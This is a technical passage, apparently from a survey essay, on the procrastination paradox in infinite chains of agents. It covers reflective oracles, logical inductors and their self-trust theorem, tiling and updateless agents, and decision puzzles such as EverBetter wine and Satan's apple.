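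The oracle may also answer yes to every agent, and then nobody presses. This is consistent because B(i+1) always outputs 1, and Q(i) still outputs 1 whenever B(i+1) does. When B(i) asks about Q(i), every answer is yes, so B(i) outputs 1 as well. None of these outputs depends on an actual press. The existence theorem lets one fix these answers in advance and then fill in the oracle's other answers, so a complete reflective oracle of this kind exists.

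There are also solutions in between. If agent 0 presses with probability 1/4, agent 1 with probability 1/8, agent 2 with probability 1/16 and so on, there is about a 58 percent chance that nobody ever presses, yet the oracle still answers as if a press were certain.

### Nothing selects the good solution

In the proof-based versions, the agents' theories determine what happens. Agents that share plain PA all press, and agents in an endless chain of full trust all wait. The definition of a reflective oracle permits both outcomes and favours neither. The agents can't break the tie by resolving to press when they are indifferent, because they can't tell whether the oracle's "no" at the threshold is arbitrary or required by the rules.

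"Nobody presses" is not a Nash equilibrium, since agent 0 would gain by pressing if nobody else did. This doesn't contradict the theorem about equilibria, which covers finite games in which a program computes the outcome from the players' actions and halts. The theorem doesn't cover this game because no program can check infinitely many actions and then report that nobody pressed.

The designers could add a small reward for pressing, which would make every agent press, but then no agent would ever leave the button to a successor.

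A small penalty for pressing has a worse effect. Suppose that each agent loses 0.1 by pressing, so it presses if the probability of a later press is below 0.9 and waits if it is above. The oracle's answers then can't all match what the agents do. Because the agents act independently, either a later press is certain from every point in the line, or its probability shrinks towards 0 further along the line. In the first case every agent waits, so there is no press. In the second, all the agents beyond some point press, so the probability doesn't shrink. A solution still exists, because reflective oracles exist, but in every solution at most one agent ever presses, and the oracle gives every agent at least a 90 percent probability of a later press.

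The agents also have to share one oracle. Wyeth and colleagues describe a reflective oracle as selecting a solution that is common knowledge among the players, but they find it hard to justify assuming that all players use the same oracle. Suppose that each agent i has its own reflective oracle, according to which only agent i+1 presses the button. Every agent then waits, and the button is never pressed.

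### Programs that never halt

Later definitions also cover programs that may run forever. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) uses a version in which the oracle answers as if each program output 1 with some probability q. The value of q must be at least the program's actual probability of outputting 1, and at most 1 minus its probability of outputting 0. If the program might not halt, q can lie anywhere between these bounds, so the oracle determines how to divide the probability of running forever between the two outputs.

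B(i) can now search the line directly by running A(i), A(i+1) and so on until it finds a press. If nobody presses, B(i) runs forever, and the oracle may set q to 1. If the oracle does this for every B(i), all the agents may wait, so the bad solution remains.

One could instead require the oracle to count every endless run as a 0. In Taylor's version this would rule out the bad solution, because an agent facing a line in which nobody pressed would get the answer no, and would press. But no oracle can meet this requirement for all programs. The agents that lose 0.1 by pressing are programs too, and the oracle's answers about them would have to match what they do, which is impossible. Reflective oracles can exist only because their answers about endless runs are partly unconstrained, which also allows agents to wait forever.

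### Choosing by a fixed rule

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, studies the choice among self-consistent answers in a different setting, where people hear a prediction and react to it. For example, a founder asks an oracle how likely a startup is to succeed. Investors will also read the answer, and 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each be correct if announced. Heitzig worries that a capable system could learn to pick the answer that suits it. The proposed oracle therefore has no discretion and reports a set of probabilities fixed by a rule. This is the smallest set that contains exactly the probabilities that could result from people acting on some subset of it. The empty subset counts as no answer.

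To apply this rule to the button, suppose the oracle makes one announcement to the whole line about the probability that somebody presses, and the agents wait only if the announcement makes them certain that somebody will press. Without an announcement they press, so the announced set must contain 1. If they act on "1", they wait and nobody presses, so the set must also contain 0. No other outcome is possible, so the oracle announces "0 or 1". Agents that take both possibilities seriously are not certain that somebody will press, so they press.

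However, the rule does not favor good outcomes in general. In Heitzig's worked version of the startup example, the reported set contains 0.1 but not 0.8 or 0.9. The startup's chance of success is 0.4 without any announcement, and repeated announcements and reactions lower it to 0.1.

How the agents reason about each other could also break the tie. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) use reflective oracles to define agents that predict their own actions along with the rest of the world. Such an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do, so it cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma with an exact copy of itself. In the button problem, an agent that believed all the others were exact copies of itself would take its own waiting as evidence that nobody would press, so it would press.

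This argument works only if the agents are almost perfectly alike. If each later agent had even an independent 1 percent chance of pressing, whatever the present agent did, one of them would be certain to press eventually, and waiting would again seem to lose nothing. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, their agents come close to acting optimally given their own beliefs. But the agents that wait forever in Taylor's version also act optimally given the oracle's answers, so this kind of optimality doesn't guarantee that the button gets pressed.

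### Making late presses count for less

Fallenstein suggested requiring utility to depend continuously on the actions, so that sufficiently late actions make very little difference. For example, if a first press at time t is worth 0.9^t, then an agent deciding at time t gets at most 0.9 times as much value from waiting as from pressing, and gets that much only if the next agent presses. So the agent presses, whatever the oracle's answers about later agents.

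Discounting also removes the false solution. Let V(i) be the value that the oracle's answers imply for the line from agent i onwards, scaled so that a press by agent i is worth 1. If nobody presses, V(i) is 0.9 times V(i+1). Since no V can exceed 1, every V(i) is at most 0.9, therefore at most 0.81, and so on, so it must be 0. Without discounting, B(i) and B(i+1) only need to have the same probability, which can be 1.

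A penalty for pressing no longer forces the oracle to err either. Suppose that pressing lowers an agent's utility by 0.2, to 0.8. A press by somebody else is worth 0.9 to it one step later, 0.81 two steps later and about 0.73 three steps later. The agent therefore waits if the next press is one or two steps away, and otherwise presses. This rule is satisfied if every third agent would press when nobody had pressed already. The oracle still selects among three such solutions, but somebody presses in each of them, with the first press at step 0, 1 or 2.

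Wyeth and colleagues make a similar assumption in their results on optimal play, that the weights on future rewards have a finite sum. An agent can then estimate the value of an action as accurately as it likes by looking a finite distance ahead, because the rewards after that point carry little total weight. If each step's weight is 0.9 times the previous one, the first 44 steps carry 99 percent of the total. These results therefore don't apply to the original button problem, in which a press counts equally at any time.

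Taylor thought that continuous utility might be the right requirement, but had a doubt about it. Continuity implies that there is some time t such that it would be almost as good for a wonderful civilization to exist for t steps and then die as for it to exist forever. With the weights above, 44 steps are worth 99 percent of an endless future. A discount factor of 0.999999 raises this to about 4.6 million steps, and any factor below 1 gives a finite number. Someone who thinks that no finite number of steps is almost as good as forever values the endless future in a way that no such discount can represent.

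Without discounting, agents that consult a reflective oracle can fail to preserve things as well as fail to get things done. Suppose each agent can keep a civilization alive for one more step without giving anything up, and only lasting forever has any value. The oracle can, without contradiction, assign probability 0 to the civilization lasting forever. Each agent then gains nothing by keeping it alive, and may let it die.

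## Agents that learn to trust their later beliefs

An ordinary program can compute a *logical inductor*, though far too slowly to be practical, whereas no ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle or the probabilities in Christiano's logic. A logical inductor's first probabilities for mathematical sentences can be almost anything, but it improves them as proofs come in. In the long run, it learns to trust its later beliefs over its current ones. Löb's theorem doesn't block this kind of self-trust, but agents that rely on a logical inductor can still leave pressing the button to each other forever.

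### Prices that no trader can exploit

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats the probability of a sentence as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. Each day the inductor posts prices at which traders may buy or sell. Meanwhile, a separate process slowly prints the theorems of a theory such as PA.

A trader here is a strategy that a program can compute for day n in time polynomial in n. It exploits the market if its possible losses stay bounded while its possible gains grow without bound. A gain or loss counts as possible if the theorems printed so far don't rule it out. A sequence of prices is a logical inductor if no trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues construct one by simulating the traders and using a fixed-point theorem to set prices they can't exploit.

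This one condition forces the inductor to learn patterns long before it has proofs. Suppose each day brings a new program that will halt only after centuries. If the price of "this program halts" stayed near 60 cents, a trader could keep buying shares and eventually collect $1 on each. The price therefore has to approach $1, even though nobody has run the programs. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, suggests using such prices for sentences like "my opponent cooperates" while the search for a proof continues.

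Sentences about the inductor's own prices don't cause contradictions. An example is the sentence "on day n, the price of this sentence is below 80 cents", which works like Alice's promotion. As n grows, its price on day n approaches 80 cents, and no trader can predict which side of 80 it will fall on.

### The self-trust theorem

In ordinary probability theory, someone who knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince them that Miss Scarlet is the murderer should already be convinced today. Logical inductors come to follow a similar rule about what they will learn from further computation. The probability an inductor assigns to a sentence today approaches the probability it expects to assign later.

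The self-trust theorem concerns the cases in which the later price is high. For each day n, choose a sentence φn, a later day f(n), a threshold pn and a small positive margin δn, all by rules that a program can follow efficiently. Let Hn be 0 if the price of φn on day f(n) is at most pn, and 1 if that price is above pn + δn. In between, Hn rises in a straight line from 0 to 1. Write En for the inductor's expectation on day n, and count φn as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Then:

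En(φn × Hn) ≥ pn × En(Hn), up to an error that goes to 0 as n grows.

Dividing both sides by En(Hn) shows that if the inductor assumes it will later give φn a probability above pn, it now gives φn a probability of at least about pn. For example, it may consider a conjecture unlikely today but still give it a probability of at least about 95 percent on the assumption that it will later be more than 95 percent sure.

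Hn must rise gradually because self-referential sentences would make the theorem false if a sharp cutoff replaced Hn. Let φn be "on day f(n), the price of this sentence is below 50 cents". If the price on that day is 50 cents or more, the sentence is false, and the inductor would be wrong to defer to that price.

The theorem resembles a soundness schema, with "I will later be 99 percent sure of φ" in place of "T′ proves φ". The later beliefs come from the same inductor, so this trust doesn't require a sequence of ever weaker theories. But a parent agent needs more than this kind of trust to delegate work to a successor.

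The guarantee holds only in the limit. Changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor, so on any particular day it may badly misjudge its later beliefs. Garrabrant and colleagues have only poor bounds on how fast the errors shrink.

Dividing by En(Hn) is also a problem if the probability that the inductor gives to a high later price goes to 0. Both sides of the inequality then go to 0, so it holds whatever the inductor believes about φn. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee about futures that the inductor has almost ruled out, such as those that follow a very unusual rewrite.

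Finally, the theorem is about beliefs, not actions. An agent can be sure that its later self will judge a plan correctly and still doubt that its later self will carry it out.

### Later than any deadline

Suppose the inductor learns from PA, and consider a program that searches for a PA-proof of 0 = 1. The sentence "this program halts" is false, but PA can't refute it, because refuting it would amount to proving PA's own consistency.

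The price of this sentence can't fall to $0. If it did, a trader could buy one share when the price first fell below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents and so on. The trader would spend at most $1 on an unlimited number of shares, and no theorem would ever rule out that they all pay out. By a similar argument, the price can't rise to $1, so it settles somewhere in between.

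PA does refute "this program halts within a million steps", and the same sentence for any other number, so the price of each such sentence goes to 0. Garrabrant and colleagues prove the stronger result that, for any computable function f, the price on day n of "this program halts within f(n) steps" goes to 0. They say such programs belong in the "don't hold your breath" category.

If the price of "this program halts" settles at 3 cents, the inductor ends up assigning 3 percent probability to the program halting at some time, but 0 percent to its halting by any particular date. All of the 3 percent falls on nonstandard times, as does the press that agents in Herreshoff's chain expect. An agent with an open-ended goal might also rely on a press that never comes, by connecting its button to this program. It would prefer the program even to a device that works 2 percent of the time.

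In an endless line of agents, the leftover probability is always large enough to justify waiting, so even 3 percent matters, although each agent could press the button itself.

Let agent n decide on day n whether to press, using that day's prices from one shared inductor. A press at any time is worth 1, and an agent that presses loses 0.02 for the effort. Let L(n) be the sentence "some agent after agent n presses". Agent n presses if the price of L(n) is below 0.98, and waits otherwise.

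1. Running the inductor up to day k shows whether agent k presses. L(n) therefore states that a certain program halts, namely the one that checks agents n+1, n+2 and so on until it finds one that presses.
2. Suppose that infinitely many agents press. Then all these programs halt, and the inductor learns the pattern, so the price of L(n) approaches $1. From some day on it is above 98 cents, and nobody presses after that, which is a contradiction.
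3. So only finitely many agents press. After the last of them, every agent waits, which means that the price of L(n) is always at least 98 cents. But L(n) is now false.

If the designers let the inductor run past that last day before the first agent consults it, no agent ever presses the button. An agent can press only while the inductor is still immature, so in this problem more computation makes the outcome worse.

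PA can't refute L(n) on any of these later days. If it refuted one of these sentences, it would refute all the later ones, the inductor would learn that pattern too, and the price would fall to 0. But for any computable f, the price of "some agent presses between day n and day f(n)" goes to 0. The inductor therefore places nearly all of the 98 percent on presses that come after any deadline a program can calculate. Making the button easier to press doesn't help, because even if the penalty for pressing is only 0.001, the same argument shows that the price stays at or above 99.9 cents.

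The argument shows that the presses must stop at some point. Each agent can accept all of it and still expect the last press to come after its own turn.

A deadline solves the problem, as it did for Herreshoff's agents. Giving late presses less value also solves it, because the probability assigned to presses beyond every computable deadline then adds almost nothing to the value of waiting.

### From later beliefs to later actions

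The first tiling result for agents that use a logical inductor takes the second way out by assuming that utility depends continuously on the agent's actions. Very late actions then hardly matter, which excludes the button problem.

The agent in this result chooses between two actions each day and takes the one with the higher expected utility. It could also hand its choices over to a rival program for a while. For any fixed number of steps, say ten, the agent comes to expect that its own next ten choices will do at least as well as the rival's. (The comparison measures gains relative to what is still at stake, since otherwise every difference would shrink to nothing.)

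The proof requires the expected utility of "I take some action" to approach that of the particular action the agent takes, even if the rival chose the last few actions. This can fail if the environment predicts the agent's action and punishes it, whatever it is. If the agent has two actions to choose from, "I take some action" is then worth 0, but each action seems to be worth 1/2 because the agent takes it only about half the time, and this gives the agent a reason to hand over control.

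The result is also narrow. The agent must be able to compute the rival's moves quickly and in advance, so the rival can't react to its surroundings, and the agent learns nothing about trusting a program it can't predict. The number of steps must also stay fixed, because the proof extends trust one step at a time, and the error at each step shrinks at its own rate. Similarly, a swimmer who wants to reach an island that keeps drifting away may be sure that steady swimming would get there, but still stay on the beach for fear of giving up at one of the many strokes.

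In *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, a 2018 post, the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor tried a different argument that looks only one step ahead. On each move, the agent now chooses both an action and the program that will make the next move. Diffractor concluded that an agent that maximises expected utility will always choose another such agent as its successor.

Suppose that some other program B looked like a better successor. A maximiser in B's place could work out what B was about to do, do the same thing, and choose the same program to come next. B therefore has no advantage over a maximiser. The argument rests on four assumptions:

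- "I take some action" has the same expected utility as the action the agent actually takes.
- The environment is fair, so finding out that the maximiser takes an action is no worse news than finding out that another program takes it.
- The maximiser can compute B's move in time to copy it. Diffractor imagines an environment that rewards a "hamster dance". An agent that only half remembers the steps would prefer to become a program that knows them, unless it can compute the steps itself.
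- Today's expectation, given some fact, equals what the agent now expects its later expectation to be, given the same fact.

Diffractor found it plausible that logical inductors satisfy the fourth assumption in the limit, but had no proof. A commenter objected that an inductor never becomes certain of a true sentence it can't prove. Diffractor replied that the assumption was meant only for facts the agent has settled by the later date, but also reported now being less confident in it.

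Even with all four assumptions, the argument requires exact equalities, and a logical inductor provides only approximate ones. The argument also conflicts with exploration. An agent gets sensible estimates for actions it would not normally take only if it sometimes tries them at random, but then it doesn't always take the best action, and the argument fails.

Diffractor was unsure how such an agent would handle the procrastination paradox. The line of agents with the 98-cent rule gives a reason for pessimism. Those agents already maximise expected utility, according to their own prices, by waiting forever. A guarantee that each maximiser's successor will also be a maximiser would preserve this behaviour.

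### Trust between the choices of one updateless agent

*Understanding Trust*, a 2025 paper by Demski and colleagues, defines trust in terms of preferences rather than proofs. One agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the opportunity. The two may be the same agent at different times.

The agents in the paper follow *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent takes the action that it would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything. For example, suppose a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks you for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $100, but only if you would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, most decision theories recommend keeping the $10. But before the flip, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average, so an agent that followed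 one of those theories would want to rewrite itself to pay on heads. An updateless agent doesn't need to rewrite itself because it would already pay.

A *policy* gives an action for each possible observation. Some actions are self-modifying, meaning they force the agent's response to some other observation. The theorems give conditions under which the agent never strictly prefers such an action.

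The first theorem is about an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. The theorem assumes only *policy fairness*, meaning that a policy's expected utility depends only on the behaviour it produces. Any policy with self-modifications then has an equally good counterpart that behaves the same way without them. The proof is short because it hardly involves trust. The agent fixes every action in one calculation, so it never has to rely on a later decision that it can't foresee.

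The second theorem is about an agent that chooses its response to each observation separately, and so can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or green button twice, with no memory of the first choice, and gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for a mixture. If it expects to choose red on the other occasion, it will choose red on this one. It would then have a reason to commit itself in advance to choosing green both times.

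Demski and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming *policy coordination*, which means that if a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each action in that policy must also look at least as good as the agent's own action. Suppose the agent strictly preferred some self-modifying action. Fairness implies that the counterpart policy without self-modification is just as good overall. By coordination, its action at this point must then look at least as good as the self-modifying one, which contradicts the strict preference.

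The authors are not satisfied with this proof. They write that the agent's self-trust comes from "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good". The coordination assumption already includes the trust that the theorem was supposed to explain.

Their third theorem makes the agent reason about how it decides. It knows that it will follow its decision procedure, but it need not know which action will result. The theorem allows only self-modifications that change a single response, and the argument goes as follows:

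1. Rewriting a response is worth the same as pretending to rewrite it, if the agent would give the new response anyway. (The paper pictures a robot that only pretends to use a soldering iron on its own circuits.)
2. That is worth no more than the best combination of an ordinary action now and a response later.
3. That, in turn, is worth no more than acting now and knowing only that the later response will be the one from the best combination. This assumption is called *faith in joint argmax*.
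4. The agent is certain that its usual way of choosing the later response will find the one from the best combination. This is a new coordination assumption.
5. So some ordinary action, with the later response left to the agent's usual procedure, is at least as good as the rewrite.

Step 3 is the most demanding. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and say it almost violates the Vingean principle.

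Faith in joint argmax also forbids the agent to expect too little of its later choices but allows it to expect too much, as the paper mentions in passing. The agents with the 98-cent rule expect too much. An agent that overrates its successors doesn't want to modify them, so a theorem of this form can't be used to detect procrastination.

### Removing perfect self-knowledge

Demski and colleagues would like to replace the idealised probabilities in these theorems with a logical inductor. One difficulty is that an updateless agent relies on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs are almost arbitrary.

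Another problem, which *Is logic epistemically appropriate?* points out, is that an inductor's changes in belief are not ordinary Bayesian updates on new information. An agent that notices this will expect its later self to do worse than a Bayesian would, and will want to rewrite itself. In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat modified the inductor so that each day's complete price list counts as an observation, which makes the changes Bayesian updates. Demski and colleagues conjecture that further conditions of this sort would be enough for a tiling theorem, but they don't prove one.

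A second paper, *Communication & Trust*, followed in 2025. According to Demski's *understanding trust project update* from January 2026, the paper drops the special class of self-modifying actions with known effects and instead gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. Demski calls this an incremental improvement. In *coherent care*, a later essay, Demski is still trying to settle on an achievable next theorem. *Abram Demski*, a profile from the research training programme MATS, describes a shift away from updateless agents and towards two inductors, one representing human science and the other AI progress. Demski asks when one should trust the other. The self-trust theorem doesn't answer this because it covers only an inductor's trust in itself.

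*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens the most demanding assumption of the third theorem. If the agent's expectation in step 3 falls short by at most ε, a self-modifying action can look better than the best ordinary one by at most ε. The paper then considers an agent that chooses repeatedly and learns from the rewards. Under further conditions, the average apparent advantage of self-modification goes to 0. One version requires the agent to keep trying every combination of actions forever, though more and more rarely.

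An average that goes to 0 still permits occasional rounds in which the agent prefers to modify itself, and one permanent rewrite may be enough to lose whatever the designers wanted to preserve. The method also needs feedback, because the agent corrects its estimates by comparing the rewards it expected with the rewards it got. In the button problem, an agent that waits never receives a reward that proves it wrong, because a press might always come later.

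## Satan's apple and the ever-better wine

So far, every agent that never pressed the button wrongly expected that it would be pressed later. Philosophers have puzzles that end just as badly without this error. In these puzzles, a decision-maker faces infinitely many choices, knows all the relevant facts and has a good reason for each choice, but still ends up with one of the worst possible results.

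### A bottle that improves forever

John Pollock posed the simplest of these puzzles in 1983. In a passage that Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints, Pollock describes EverBetter Wine, which keeps improving forever, and asks when we should drink it. A mortal owner can drink it towards the end of life, but an immortal owner has no best time to drink it, because the wine would always be better later.

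Suppose the wine is worth (k − 1)/k if its owner drinks it on day k. It is worth 0 on day 1, 0.5 on day 2, 0.9 on day 10 and 0.99 on day 100. On every day, drinking it tomorrow is better than drinking it today. An owner who always waits for this reason never opens the bottle and gets 0.

Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, uses the same numbers for an agent that can collect a single reward on a day of its choice. If the agent lives for m days, it should collect on day m. As m grows, the agent waits longer, and in the limit it never collects, although it could have had a reward as close to 1 as it liked.

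The owner has no false beliefs about the wine, but values waiting by what it makes possible rather than by what the owner will actually do later. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) identify this mistake in a harsher puzzle in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*. God offers a man in Purgatory two days in Heaven if he first spends one day in Hell. Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, so he accepts. Each time he is about to leave Hell, God offers the same deal again. After n deals he has earned 2n days in Heaven, but he accepts every deal and stays in Hell forever. His mistake is to judge each offer without considering which later offers he will accept.

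The wine's owner can avoid this mistake and still not know when to drink. Suppose the owner correctly foresees what they would do on every later day. If they would drink on one of those days, waiting is better, because the wine will have improved by then. If they would never drink, they should drink now. So they should drink on a given day if and only if they would not drink on any later day. As with Yablo's list, no pattern of choices satisfies this rule. An owner who always makes the best choice given their later ones can't always foresee those later choices correctly.

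### Hutter's lazy agent

Hutter's phrase for this behaviour is "immortal agents are lazy", the heading of a longer example in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, which presents a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. In the example, s consecutive days of work earn s² days of holiday. A day of holiday is worth 1 and a day of work 0.

An agent that lives for 110 days should work for the first 10 and take the other 100 off. Splitting up the work gives it fewer days off. If it alternates between two days of work and four days of holiday, it has only about two thirds of its days off. An agent that lives for m days should begin with s days of work, where s + s² = m. An agent that lives for 10,100 days should therefore start with 100 days of work, and one that lives for 1,001,000 days should start with 1,000.

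If m goes to infinity, the agent never reaches its first holiday. It keeps putting off the reward and works forever for a total reward of 0. Learning the rule by trial and error probably doesn't help either, because an agent that discovers the rule will apply it in the same way.

So Hutter's remark is correct for an agent that always does what would be best if its lifetime were finite but enormous. It isn't true of every immortal agent that doesn't discount future rewards. An agent could work for one day and rest for one, then work for two and rest for four, then work for three and rest for nine, and so on. The share of its days spent resting would approach 100 percent.

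Judging plans by their long-run average reward would favour this schedule over endless work, but it brings back the problem in another form. Changing the first k days of a plan, however large k is, doesn't change its infinite average. An agent that cares only about the average therefore loses nothing by wasting today if it starts on a good plan tomorrow, and since the same will be true tomorrow, it can put off starting forever.

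### An apple in infinitely many pieces

In the puzzle that Arntzenius and colleagues call Satan's apple, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes. God will expel her from the Garden of Eden if she takes infinitely many pieces, but nothing bad happens if she takes only finitely many. She wants above all to stay, and after that to eat as much apple as possible.

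*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) assigns specific values and times to the story. The first piece is half the apple, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. Each piece's value to Eve equals its size, and expulsion has a value of −10 for her. Satan offers the first piece after one minute, the second 30 seconds later, and the third 15 seconds after that, and he has offered them all by the end of the second minute.

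The first piece, half the apple, gains Eve 0.5 whatever she does about the rest. If she takes only finitely many of the others, she can safely take this one too. If she takes infinitely many of the others, she has to leave the Garden with or without it. The same argument works for every other piece, so Eve takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. She would have had 0 by refusing every piece, and about 0.999 by stopping after ten.

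Suppose first that Eve has to choose all her pieces at once. Satan's argument then contains a fallacy, which Arntzenius and colleagues explain by comparison with getting dressed. If a pair of green trousers goes better than any other pair with every choice of shoes, socks and shirt, you should wear the green trousers. There are only finitely many outfits, so at least one is best, and a best outfit must include the green trousers because swapping them in would improve any outfit without them. This reasoning depends on there being a best outfit, but Eve has no best selection of pieces, since she can improve any finite selection by adding one more. So although each piece is worth adding to any given selection, it doesn't follow that she should choose them all.

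### The power to bind oneself

If Eve has to decide about one piece at a time, the right choice depends on how her decisions affect each other. If she can bind herself at the start to taking, say, exactly the first million pieces, she is again choosing a whole selection at once, and many plans are excellent though none is best.

Without this power, she might still believe that her present choice influences her later ones. If taking the first piece would lead her to take all the others, and refusing it would lead her to refuse them all, she should refuse it. But the influence has to be extremely reliable. If, after refusing, she still had an independent chance of one in ten million of taking each later piece, she would be certain to take infinitely many.

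In the remaining case, Eve is sure that her present choice doesn't influence her later ones. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that she is then rationally required to take every piece, and so to get herself expelled. Announcing a plan to stop after a million pieces doesn't help, because taking the next piece will still be better than refusing it.

They try to make this easier to accept by replacing Eve with infinitely many advisors in separate cubicles, each of whom decides about one piece on her behalf. Advisor 37 can't affect what the others do. If they take infinitely many pieces, refusing piece 37 won't save Eve, and if they don't, taking it won't harm her. So advisor 37 should take it, and so should all the others. (An advisor who thought that the others were very similar might treat refusing as evidence that they would refuse too. Arntzenius and colleagues reject this reasoning, because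 they hold that only the effects of a choice count.)

On their view, Eve has done nothing irrational. People like her suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". The usual example of binding is Ulysses, who has himself tied to the mast because he expects the Sirens to distort his judgement. Eve's values never change and she reasons well throughout, but she needs to bind herself as much as he does.

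Another of their examples is closer to the button. Fred has to say "0" or "1" on each of infinitely many occasions, and wins a large prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he is always indifferent, and he says "0" every time. Arntzenius and colleagues say that this was irrational only if he could have made winning more likely by forming an intention at the start, and didn't. They don't accept that a series of choices can be irrational when no choice in it is, because people only ever face particular decisions at particular times.

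Meacham rejects this defence. Eve would have been fine if she could have bound herself, but that is a different situation, and it doesn't excuse a decision theory that leads her to disaster in this one. Meacham grants that a theory isn't to blame for a result that no theory could avoid without binding, but other theories do avoid Eve's disaster without it.

Meacham's paper also bears on trust. If Eve used standard decision theory to choose a decision rule to follow during the offers, she would not choose standard decision theory, because a rule that makes her take the first 100 pieces and then stop has a much higher expected utility. So if an agent in her position could build a successor to receive the offers, it would not want the successor to decide the way it does, even if it had no doubts about the successor's beliefs or goals.

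### Stopping somewhere

One reply is to *satisfice*, or accept an option that is good enough. Meacham uses such a rule for choices with no best option. If the options' values have an upper limit, any option within a tiny distance of that limit is permissible. If they have no upper limit, any option above some huge value is permissible. With a distance of 0.001, the wine's owner may drink it on any day from day 1,000 onwards.

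This is sensible advice for somebody who has to choose a day once and for all. But when day 1,000 arrives, the rule also permits the owner to choose day 2,000. An owner who picks a new date each time the old one arrives follows the rule but never drinks the wine. The rule doesn't help Eve if she decides piece by piece, because she has only two options each time, and taking the piece is the better one.

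*Resolute choice* offers Eve a way to stop. It is the idea that a rational person can carry out a plan because they adopted it, even if they would now choose differently without it. Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen have each defended versions of this idea. If Eve has planned to stop after a million pieces, she must stop. But she could just as well have chosen a million and one, and when that piece is in front of her, her only reason to refuse it is that she once picked a number.

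Others would have Eve evaluate whole plans instead of single acts. Meacham describes a "cohesive" decision theory, under which an agent should follow the complete strategy that it would have rated highest with its initial beliefs. This resembles the updateless decision theory that Demski and colleagues use. In Eve's case no strategy is rated highest, so the theory can only require her to follow one that is good enough. She may therefore stop, but she doesn't have to, because after any number of pieces some good enough strategy takes one more.

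In *Plans And Decisions*, Pollock (2005) also argues that the objects of rational choice are plans, but gives up the search for an optimal one. Pollock instead proposes "locally global planning", a process that has no precise target and never terminates. This suits a problem in which every plan can be improved, but the wine's owner must still open the bottle at some point.

The best answer seems to be to choose a plan that is good enough and then stick to it. Sticking to it is hard for Eve but can be easy for an agent that writes its successor's code. If the agent builds a successor that simply presses the button at step 1,000, it has bound itself in the sense Arntzenius and colleagues have in mind.

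### Values that drop at infinity

One can also try to rule out the values that make the puzzles possible. An obvious proposal is that values must have an upper limit. This does block some related traps, such as a series of bets that Vann McGee devised against anybody whose values have no limit, and that *Trust in Bayes* discusses. In the version that Arntzenius and colleagues give, somebody tosses a coin until it lands tails:

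- Bet 1 pays $3 if the first tails comes on toss 1, and loses $1 if tails never comes.
- Bet 2 pays $9 if it comes on toss 2, and loses $4 if it comes on toss 1.
- Bet 3 pays $21 if it comes on toss 3, and loses $10 if it comes on toss 2.

The bets continue with ever larger stakes. Each has a positive expected value, but anyone who takes them all loses exactly $1. For example, if the first tails comes on toss 2, they win $9 and lose $10. The trap requires stakes that grow without limit, so it fails against someone for whom extra money eventually means almost nothing.

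However, a limit doesn't help with the wine or the apple, because the wine is never worth more than 1 and all of Eve's outcomes are worth between −10 and 1. Arntzenius and colleagues also call such restrictions a "craven line of retreat", because some preferences that look perfectly coherent require unlimited values. Their example is a Methuselah who would give up a dollar for any chance of a longer life, however small, if the extra life were long enough.

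In both problems, the values of plans are discontinuous. Two plans are close if they agree for a long time before they differ, so "drink on day 1,000" is close to "never drink", and "drink on day 1,000,000" is closer still. The values of these plans rise towards 1 as the day gets later, but never drinking is worth 0. Likewise, the value of taking the first n pieces of apple rises towards 1 as n grows, but taking them all is worth −9. If values are continuous, plans that are close enough have nearly the same value, so no such drop can occur. If each step also offers only finitely many options, there is a best plan. Continuity also makes Satan's argument valid, because a series of improvements, one piece at a time, can never lead to something worse.

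A jump in value at the limit does harm only if the value drops. Suppose the goal is never to break a vase. The plans "break it on day n" approach "never break it" as n grows, and the value jumps up from 0 to 1, so never breaking the vase is still the best plan. This is a safety goal, and no safety goal can cause a drop. The wine, the apple and the button all involve liveness goals, which require that the owner eventually drinks, that Eve eventually stops, and that somebody eventually presses the button.

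Whether one can insist on continuity depends on where the drop comes from. In the button problem it comes from the goal, which designers choose and can replace with a continuous one, for instance by discounting. Eve's drop comes from the expulsion rule, which she didn't make, and her wish to stay in the Garden is an ordinary one.

### Three ways to end up with nothing

The wine, apple and button problems are easy to confuse because they all end in failure after an endless series of reasonable-looking steps, but what goes wrong is different in each. The table uses the original button problem, in which an agent gains nothing toward its goal by leaving the press to someone else.

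| Puzzle | Is some option best? | Would someone who foresaw the whole series make the same choice? | Does the failure need a false belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ever-better wine | No, each day is worse than the next | No, an owner who foresaw never drinking would drink now | No, if the owner values waiting by what it makes possible |
| Satan's apple | No, one more piece is always better | Yes, because refusing one piece would not save Eve | No |
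| Button | Yes, pressing now | No, an agent who foresaw that nobody would press would press | Yes, that a later agent will press |

Correcting the agents' beliefs would solve the button problem, but it would not give the wine's owner a best day to drink. It would not help Eve either, because she already knows she will take every piece.

### A button that costs something to press

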